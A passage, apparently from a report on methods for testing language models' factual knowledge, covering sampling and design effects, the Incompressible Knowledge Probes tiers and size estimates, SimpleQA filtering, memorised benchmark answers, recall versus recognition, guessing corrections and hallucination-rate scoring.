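The usual correction divides the number of questions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per entity and r is the correlation between answers about the same entity. With 50 questions per variant and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7. The 1,500 questions then give about as much information about variants in general as 96 questions, each on a different variant. With perfect correlation, they would give only as much as 30 such questions, and adding more templates would not increase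 that number.

Repeating a question has a similar limit. GeneTuring's three attempts per question show how consistent a model is, but they add no variants. Repeats add especially little for obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues collected eight answers for each fact. When those answers showed that a model did not know the fact, a single answer led to the same conclusion about 99% of the time. When the model knew the fact at least partly, a single answer matched only 57–79% of the time. Repeats are therefore more useful in the head and torso, and extra entities are more useful in the tail.

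### How Incompressible Knowledge Probes was built

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a large attempt to measure what models know, from the best-known facts to the most obscure. Li chose facts that nobody can work out from other knowledge, so a model should have to store them. The original 1,400 questions are divided equally into seven tiers. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends.

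GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly for the two easiest tiers. Another 557 came from Wikidata, 345 were about computer scientists, and 97 came from manual and supplementary sources. Li used page views to find subjects of varying obscurity for the Wikidata questions, and citation counts to do the same for the scientists.

Li excluded answers that follow from a rule, names that many researchers share, and researchers in machine learning, whose work may be unusually common in training text. Questions about places and works had to include an identifying detail, because a name like "Putnam" could mean a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. A later check removed another 89 questions, mainly because of ambiguous names, and left 1,311.

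The table shows the results for some models from 2026, in per cent.

| Model | Overall | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 60 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 77.3 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 71.0 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 71 | 29 | 10 |
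| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 81 | 41 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.0 | 99 | 99 | 68 | 34 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

With at most 200 questions per tier, the standard error for a score near 60% is about 3.5 points. GPT-5.5's 7-point lead over Claude Fable 5 in the sixth tier would not be conclusive if the models had answered separate samples. They answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question would be more precise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page provides the individual results of 170 models for such comparisons.

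Li acknowledges that 200 questions per tier is not the best allocation. Nearly every model answers the two easiest tiers correctly, so those 400 questions add little information. But the best allocation depends on the model. To estimate the overall score, Neyman allocation would put about 63% of the questions in the two hardest tiers for GPT-5.5, but almost half in the third and fourth tiers for Gemma 4 31B. Equal allocation is therefore a reasonable choice for a test of 201 models.

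### From score to model size

Li's main purpose was to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the overall score fitted a simple line:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line fitted to scores and model sizes rises about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size and explains 91% of the variation in scores. For GPT-5.5's score of 82.6, it gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

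More questions would hardly narrow that interval. Calculated from the tier scores, the standard error of GPT-5.5's overall score is about 0.7 points, which corresponds to 11% in estimated size. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models of the same size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering and 181 billion when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion, and Li attributes the low figure partly to its frequent refusals.

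The estimates also depend heavily on scoring. An earlier version of the paper deducted a point for each wrong answer but raised any negative tier score to zero, although the text described the scores differently. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, showed that this floor favoured small models, which guess more. The floor flattened the line, which inflated the estimates for the largest models. When they removed the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion.

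Li replied that other scoring choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version does not penalise wrong answers and reports ranges. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, instead uses how well models have memorised famous texts, a method that produces only lower bounds on size.

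Li's finding that newer open models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis in several ways and got the same result each time.

### Using reference models to assign tiers

Li assigned questions to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not.

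This makes the strata depend on the outcome being measured. The smallest reference model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, scores 94% in the first tier and 15% in the second because its own success or failure sets the boundary between them. SmolLM2-360M, a model of similar size that was not used in the sorting, falls only from 82% to 54%. The strongest reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drops from 94% in the sixth tier to 11% in the seventh, while GPT-5.5 drops from 67% to 20%. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the size estimates for this reason.

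The sorting also pushes faulty questions into the hardest tiers. If the answer key is wrong, good models appear to fail, and the question looks obscure. When Li corrected some answers, those questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth. A guessable question can also end up in the seventh tier if all six models guess wrong. One question there asks which country Tadekho Hill is in, and a model that has never heard of it might well guess Canada.

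Another problem is that Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. Li treats this as a sign of ambiguity. Some of these questions probably were ambiguous, but models can also know different facts. When Aijaz and colleagues compared models from different families, the facts that both models knew made up only 16–61% of those that at least one knew. Removing questions that reflect such differences exaggerates how consistently larger models know what smaller ones know, and it strengthens the relationship between score and size.

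Li checked for this circularity by leaving each model out of the calculation in turn, and the fit barely changed. This shows that no single model determines the line, but the reference models had already shaped the set of questions. SimpleQA, a factual test that Li's reference models did not sort, provides better evidence. Size explained 90% of the variation among the ten open models with published scores. Larger models do know more, even if Li's selection exaggerates how closely knowledge tracks size.

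Reference models can still help design a sample without distorting it. A test maker could run a model that needs little compute on every entry in the frame, form strata from its answers, and draw at random within each stratum. Since the size of each stratum is known, weighting the results by size gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy across the pool, even if the model sorted the entries badly. Li's tiers cannot be weighted this way, because the number of facts in each is unknown and the filters removed questions based on how models answered them.

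## What goes wrong when a test uses only known items?

A test of famous entities can lead people to conclude that a model knows a field when it knows only the best-known part. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of questions about the most popular films, but its score would be 10.9% if every title counted equally. A random sample from a very large pool can lead to the opposite mistake, by making a model look as if it knows almost nothing.

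*NumLeak* describes a similar gap in finance. The researchers asked nine leading models for the figure that a public data series lists for a given date. One series was the market excess return, which is the US stock market's return minus that of a safe investment. It comes from the Fama–French library, a standard source for economists. The strongest models' answers had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with the published figures, but these models recalled five other series in the same library much less accurately. Testing only the market return might suggest that the models had stored the whole library.

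### Only what the test maker thinks of

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge something to be common when examples come easily to mind. Hu and colleagues attribute the availability bias of preset questions to this habit.

The GPTKB collection suggests how much a test of known items can miss. Only 43% of the 6.1 million subjects that GPT-4.1 supplied are in Wikidata, although 85.3% proved verifiable. At least 42% of the subjects, or about 2.6 million, are therefore verifiable but missing from Wikidata, and a test that drew its subjects from Wikidata would leave them out.

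Having many people write the questions does not remove the bias. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that people wrote for OpenAI. Most of its subjects are fairly obscure, but the writers chose them, so their habits shaped the test. *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's revision of the set, found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and suggests that groups of such similar questions often came from a single writer. Nearly a third of the answers in SimpleQA are dates, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

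### Questions that every model can answer

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly everything right. GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B score nearly the same on the two easiest tiers of Li's test, although their overall scores are about 36 points apart.

Li also compared models' scores in single tiers with their overall scores. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the second tier and 0.97 for the third. Some correlation is automatic because each tier counts towards the overall score, but that applies equally to both tiers. The easiest tier shows little more than whether a program is a working language model. Li suggests that 200 questions, mostly from the third tier, would reproduce most of the full ranking.

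Tests can saturate within a few years. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which Kandpal and colleagues used in 2023, were already too easy for leading models when Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA in 2024. Scores are also rising on harder tests. AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has a scale from −100 to 100 and deducts marks for wrong answers. The best score at release was 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44.

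### Answers that the model has already seen

Models learn facts from training text, so a knowledge test isn't flawed if its answers appear there. *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires Wikipedia to support every answer in its closed-book set, so that models have probably had a chance to learn it.

If the training text includes the test itself, a model may know the tested facts but not others that are equally well known, and its score then represents nothing beyond the test. Giordano and Razniewski point out that test makers normally publish their answers so that others can repeat the test, which also makes the answers available to anyone collecting training text. The research group Epoch AI, which runs Google's revised test on many models, says on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it suspects the test was in the training text of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

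Memorised answers are also a problem in tests meant to measure a skill rather than recall. *MetaHarmonizer* examined a test in which models match the names of data columns to the standard names of the Genomic Data Commons, a US repository of cancer data. Five models from Anthropic and Google got 83.0–89.7% of the matches right and beat a purpose-built program by at least 10 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the standard names.

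The new names may have been harder to match for other reasons, but a second check also suggests memorization. Three of the five models could produce 80–100% of the standard names without seeing the list. Almost none of them could continue the list in its original order, so a test for word-for-word copying alone would have missed this.

### Do models predict molecular values or retrieve them?

Chemists want to use language models to predict the properties of new molecules. But the usual tests use molecules whose properties are already published, so a correct answer could come from a general understanding of chemistry or from a memorised number.

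Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, looked for memorised numbers by comparing the digits in models' answers with those in the published values. They gave each model a molecule's structure as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes atoms and bonds, and asked for a property such as solubility in water. When a model gets the first digit right, it will nearly always get the next one right too if it has memorised the value, but only about one time in ten if it is estimating.

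The study tested nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families on three collections that date from before 2018. For comparison, it also included measurements of antiviral drugs published after the models' training data ended, and two sets of numbers that the models had almost certainly seen. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched. The last two columns show how often the next digit also matched when the earlier ones did.

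| Values | First three digits match | Second digit also matches | Third digit also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.33 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | 0.33 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Atomization energy | 0.16 | 17.8 | 7.6 |
| New antiviral measurements | 0.13 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Boiling points on Wikipedia | 16–78 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Atomic weights | 95–100 | 99.9 | 97.7 |

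The three older collections look like the antiviral measurements, which the models cannot have memorised. Yet the median correlation between the models' answers and the published solubilities was 0.78, so the models could evidently estimate solubility fairly well without reciting published values. The digit comparison cannot rule out that they vaguely remembered some of them.

The same team found much more retrieval in a larger audit, *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), which covered 22 leading models and 12 collections. On five of the collections, more than half of the models reproduced published values digit for digit. On the other seven, only isolated model-collection pairs showed this. Whether models retrieve or predict therefore depends heavily on the collection.

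Reasoning may partly explain why the two studies differ. The audit ran the same questions at two reasoning levels and flagged retrieval 89% more often at the higher one. The earlier study's prompt for these digit comparisons told the models to answer without reasoning. The audit also tested more models and collections, which may also contribute to the difference.

Disguising the questions does not reliably prevent models from recalling memorised answers. In the earlier study, Busch and colleagues tried several disguises on numbers that the models had memorised. Hiding the property's name did not help, and inverting and rescaling the values prevented recall only in the weaker models. Recall fell to about chance level only when the researchers did both and also replaced the characters in the SMILES strings. In the audit, the strongest models sometimes recognised a collection from its original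 values even though the SMILES strings had changed.

Suppressing retrieval brought the models' prediction errors closer together in relative terms. Rankings on these collections therefore partly reflect how many published values each model reproduces, which is weak evidence of how well it would predict values for a molecule that nobody has measured.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

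Test makers often avoid saturation by discarding easy questions. For SimpleQA, each writer saw how four OpenAI models answered a draft question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. All four were versions of GPT-4 for most of the project, but towards the end one was the weaker GPT-3.5.

Suppose the writers draft 1,000 questions, then discard the 700 that all four models answer correctly and keep the other 300. A new model that can answer 690 of the discarded questions and 120 of the remaining ones will score 40% on the finished test, although it can answer 81% of the drafts. Nobody can calculate the 81% from the 40% without knowing how the model does on the discarded questions. Even the 81% would describe only the questions that the writers thought of. A SimpleQA score therefore does not estimate accuracy for any natural pool of entities or of questions that people ask.

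The rule also includes questions that models usually get right. If each of the four models has an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one will get it wrong about 34% of the time. This helps explain how GPT-4o could score 38.2% on questions that writers had chosen because closely related models answered them incorrectly.

Google's revision reduced the set to 1,000 questions. The table shows each step, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the questions that remained. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost every question, its score is close to plain accuracy.

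| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions similar in meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions similar in wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Check conflicting sources, other than for numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
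| Check conflicting sources for numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answer | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The last two steps show how much a test's design alone can change the same model's score. Accepting answers such as 8,333 where the recorded figure was 8,282 raised the score by 1.9 points. To leave more room for improvement, Google's researchers then removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, and the score fell by 2.8 points.

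Choosing questions that particular models get wrong can also distort comparisons between models. When the researchers had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all got wrong. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the revised test than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. These changes are roughly what one would expect if the selection lowered the scores of those three models and their close relatives. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is related to Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained half a point.

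A difficulty filter also tends to keep faulty questions, for the same reason that such questions collected in Li's hardest tiers. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 random SimpleQA questions and estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. After several rounds of choosing hard questions, Google's researchers dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. Stricter checking probably explains some of the difference, and the preference for hard questions may explain more.

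Scores have risen quickly on both versions. The best model in the original SimpleQA paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of questions correctly. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* lists 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 in February 2026. On the revised test, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models' scores differ partly because some models are more willing to guess. When Epoch AI asked the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and withdrew its older scores. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to less than 1%. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, especially for cautious models.

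*The FACTS Leaderboard* also uses only hard questions in its closed-book part. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on this part was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. People who ask Gemini about popular subjects may not see the same reduction, because they also ask easy questions, which the test leaves out.

### When a model writes the questions

Language models write questions quickly, but the questions tend to be easy. For the seven-tier test, Li asked GPT-5 for questions at different levels of obscurity and varied the region and subject. About 82% of the candidates fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested. None of the 401 that entered the test was in the three hardest tiers.

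Li concludes that a model cannot reliably write factual questions beyond the limits of its own knowledge. That is surely part of the reason, since GPT-5 also has to supply the answers, but it doesn't fully explain why the questions were so easy. GPT-5 can answer many questions even in the sixth tier, so it had plenty of harder facts to choose from. It seems to favour well-known subjects even when prompted for obscure ones, much as someone trying to name an obscure film will probably think of one that many people have seen.

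It helps to take the subject and the answer from a database, as Li did for most of the harder questions. A model could still word such questions, but it would no longer determine what they are about.

### What known items are good for

Known items can show whether a model has any knowledge of a certain kind. For example, one direct question could show whether a model links rs334 to the gene HBB, while a random sample of 100 rsIDs would almost certainly miss rs334. If the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero, even a few correct answers are strong evidence that the model has stored some links between rsIDs and genes, though not that it has stored many.

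Known items also help to interpret a low score on a random sample. Without the atomic weights, the lack of matching digits in the older collections studied by Busch and colleagues might have meant only that the method could not detect memorised numbers. A test of random variants could similarly include thirty famous ones. If a model got most of those right and none of the random ones, the wording of the questions or the scoring would be unlikely to explain the zero score.

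Failure on known items is also informative, because accuracy usually falls as items become less popular. A model that does badly on the most cited variants is unlikely to do better on the rest, so a score on famous entities is a rough upper limit for the pool, unless the test maker has removed the easy questions.

The other advantage is that people ask about famous entities more often. Someone choosing a model to answer patients' questions about common genetic tests would learn more from a few hundred variants that those tests cover than from a random sample of dbSNP.

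For any of these purposes, readers need to know how the test maker chose the items. Suppose the test maker lists every variant that at least 100 papers mention, publishes the list and draws 300 variants from it at random. The score then estimates accuracy for the whole list, and the usual formula gives its standard error. If the test maker instead picks 300 familiar variants from memory, the score measures accuracy on only those 300.

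If a test maker filters out questions to make a test harder, the report should give the scores before and after filtering, the number of questions removed and the models used to remove them. The step-by-step record in *SimpleQA Verified* is a good example. Wrong answers and refusals need separate figures, because a cautious model can have the same accuracy as one that knows less.

To check for leaked answers, the test maker could publish half of the 300 questions and keep the other half private. Both halves come from the same list, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen it. The test maker could also sample variants that fewer than ten papers mention, to measure how far accuracy drops outside the famous group. The headline result should name the group tested, for example "78% of variants with at least 100 papers" rather than "78% of variants".

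## Does an answer show whether the model has the fact?

Test makers usually count a right answer as a stored fact and a wrong answer as a missing one, whichever entries they use. But a model may give a right answer by luck, or be unable to produce a fact it has stored.

### Recall and recognition

Recall means producing an answer, while recognition means picking it out from alternatives. People often recognise a name they could not recall. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar gap in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

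The researchers used about 1,700 Wikidata questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because such answers are hard to guess. Each model answered each question once with its most likely wording and 1,000 more times with random variation, and another language model graded the answers. For 64% of the questions, none of the 1,000 attempts matched Wikidata's answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

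They then ranked the candidates in several ways. Some rankings used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to each answer, or the probability that it replied "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They scored each ranking by how often the right candidate ranked higher across all pairs of one right and one wrong candidate.

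One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and ranking by probability put the right answer first in only three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true put the right answer first in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

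On average across the three models, the probe scored 40% higher than the best ranking based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

Some of those cases may be luck, especially where a model produced few different wrong answers. But the gap is large enough to matter for testing. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, while choosing the candidate the probe scored highest would have been right 32.0% of the time if the right answer had always been among the candidates. By that measure, ordinary questions failed to reveal about a third of what the models could recognise.

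GPT-3.5 never produced the codes of the rarest Gene Ontology terms, even when Bombieri and colleagues asked repeatedly and in several languages. This is good evidence that the model could not recall the codes, but weaker evidence that it had never stored them.

### Stored facts that a question does not reach

Outsiders cannot probe the largest models because the companies behind them do not give access to the models' internal activity. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model had stored a fact by recreating the text in which the fact had probably appeared during training. They started with 10,000 Wikipedia pages, selected 2,150 facts and wrote ten questions about each fact.

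To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue. They also gave it the same text followed by a question. They counted the fact as stored if, out of eight attempts, most of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

To count as recalling a fact, the model had to answer four questions without the article, getting each right in most attempts. Two were different wordings of a direct question, which follows the article's order, and two were different wordings of the reverse question. If an article states that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is which club Oasis played its first gig at, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

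GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Among leading models, storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when the questions were multiple-choice. GPT-4o's poor results in naming terms from their codes may therefore be partly a failure of recall.

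The definitions make the gap look larger because storage requires success on only one of two tasks, while recall requires success on all four questions. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of four unrelated questions would pass all four 66% of the time. The article text could also help a model work out an answer it had not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers.

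The high storage figures also come from tests of facts in Wikipedia, which most companies probably include in their training text. They are not evidence that GPT-5 has stored 95% of dbSNP.

Multiple-choice questions are a simpler way to test recognition, but they add their own errors. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model may prefer options in a certain position. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that each position held the right answer exactly twice in eight attempts. A model that always chose the first option would then score 25%, too low to count as recognising the fact. Artificial Analysis uses other checks in its Decision Index, a set of tests for models that make decisions. One test moves or rewords the options to see whether the model's choice stays the same, and another includes an option to decline.

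### More attempts and more reasoning

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In Calderon and colleagues' test, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

Reasoning can help a model answer a question even when there is nothing to work out, such as who wrote a certain book. *Thinking to Recall* tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning switched on or off. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and question set, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

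Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of templated questions. On SimpleQA Verified, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

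Related facts accounted for most of the remaining benefit of reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and asked the questions again with reasoning off but the facts supplied. This kept most of the benefit. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

Models do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a cue to reason improved its recall by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions. The gains are small, but they came from the prompt alone. The paper also reports that further training can improve recall.

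A score for stored knowledge is therefore hard to interpret without the reasoning setting and the number of attempts. With more attempts, a model is also more likely to guess a fact it doesn't know. A model that picks one of the 24 human chromosomes at random for each answer has a 98.6% chance of picking the right one at least once in 100 attempts. Counting a single correct answer as knowledge works only for answers that are very hard to guess.

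### Correcting a score for guesses

When a model answers every question, a simple formula can remove the expected number of lucky guesses. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a success rate of g. Its accuracy, p, will be

p = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for k gives the share that it knows:

k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose a model gets 12% right when asked which chromosome a variant lies on. Picking one of the 24 chromosomes at random succeeds 4.2% of the time, so the estimated share of facts the model has is (0.12 − 0.042)/(1 − 0.042), or about 8%. But always naming chromosome 1, the longest, succeeds about 8% of the time. With that as the guessing rate g, the estimate falls to (0.12 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or 4.3%.

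The better choice of g depends on how the model guesses. To get a rough idea of this, the test maker can shuffle the model's answers among the questions and count how many still match. About 8% will match if the model keeps naming chromosome 1, and about 4% if it spreads its answers evenly.

Converting the score into a number of facts makes the difference very large. A model that knows nothing and always names chromosome 1 would score about 8%. Correcting that score with the even-guess rate leaves 4%, which in a pool of a billion variants would count as 40 million facts that the model does not have.

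The correction also increases the margin of error, because it divides the standard error by 1 − g. With 100 questions, the estimate of 4.3% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. Estimates can even be negative, as when ChatGPT's 5% on the chromosome questions in GeneTuring becomes −3.3% with g at 8%. That could be chance, since the test has only 50 questions, or ChatGPT may have guessed badly or declined some questions. Raising every negative estimate to zero would bias the average over many tests upwards.

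The formula assumes that the model either has the fact or guesses blindly. Often it has partial information, such as which language a village's name comes from, and its guesses are then right more often than blind ones. Choosing a question with a guess rate close to zero is usually better than relying on the correction.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Invented entities can show how readily a model guesses. A test of variants could include made-up rsIDs of the usual length that have neither a current record nor a redirect in dbSNP. No gene is correct for these rsIDs, so any gene the model names is a guess.

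Suppose a model names a gene for 92% of random real rsIDs and 90% of invented ones. It evidently treats the two almost alike, and most of its answers about the real ones are probably guesses too. If it names a gene for 60% of the real ones and 10% of the invented ones, it can distinguish many real rsIDs from invented ones. The answers still need checking, because a model may recognize an rsID but associate it with the wrong gene.

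Invented entities with ordinary names can also show how much a model can guess from a name alone. A test maker could invent villages with Polish-sounding names and ask the model which country they are in. If it nearly always answers "Poland", its correct answers about real, obscure Polish villages are weak evidence that it has information about them.

If invented names look less natural than real ones, a model may decline to answer questions about them more often. Its answers about real entities will then seem to reflect more knowledge than they do. An invented name may also belong to a real person.

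### Refusals and scoring rules

A model that declines a question can't get it right by luck. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking a hard exam. If a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing, guessing can only help. They argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing and developers optimise models to do well on tests. They propose changing the scoring of the tests that dominate leaderboards, rather than adding more tests for falsehoods.

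A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, the chance has to be above 75%.

Refusals also change the correction for guessing, because a model can only be lucky on questions that it attempts. If it guesses with a success rate of g, there are g/(1 − g) lucky answers for every wrong one, so

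share known = share right − share wrong × g/(1 − g)

On the chromosome question, with g at 8%, a model that gets 12% right and 88% wrong has an estimated 4.3% of the facts. A model that gets 8% right and 30% wrong and declines to answer the other 62% has an estimated 5.4%, despite its lower accuracy.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test reports accuracy and wrong answers separately. Artificial Analysis lists 3,000 open-answer questions in the current version, which cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures:

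- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the questions it does not answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they give wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions they answered wrongly, were 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

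The differences were even wider in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The next table compares four of these leading models. All figures except the net scores are percentages. The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

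| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has higher accuracy than Gemini 4 Carbon but a lower net score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures, but Gemini 4 Carbon would have a higher net score than it if the penalty for each wrong answer were four points instead of one. The right penalty depends on how the model will be used. A doctor may prefer a model that declines half the questions, while someone writing a pub quiz may not mind checking a few bad answers.

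Claude Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, because it answers most questions correctly. The rate excludes lucky guesses, which count as correct answers, and includes mistakes that the model may have learned from its training text.

How often a model guesses can change a great deal without a matching change in what it knows. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate also varies with reasoning effort, and for Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. A change in accuracy score may therefore partly reflect a change in how often the model guesses.

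Artificial Analysis has partly implemented the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. Its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of wrong answers a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Suppose a model does not know 40% of the answers and has a 5% chance of guessing each one correctly. If it guessed them all instead of declining to answer, it would gain 0.2 index points for accuracy and lose 5 points for wrong answers.

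### Why obscure entries make scoring matter more

The more facts a test includes that a model doesn't have, the more often the model has to guess or decline to answer. The scoring rule therefore has little effect on a test of famous entries but a very large effect on a random sample.

Suppose a model knows the chromosome of 90% of famous variants but only 0.1% of random ones. When it does not know, it either always declines or always guesses, with an 8% chance of being right. The table shows its expected accuracy in per cent and its net score in each case.

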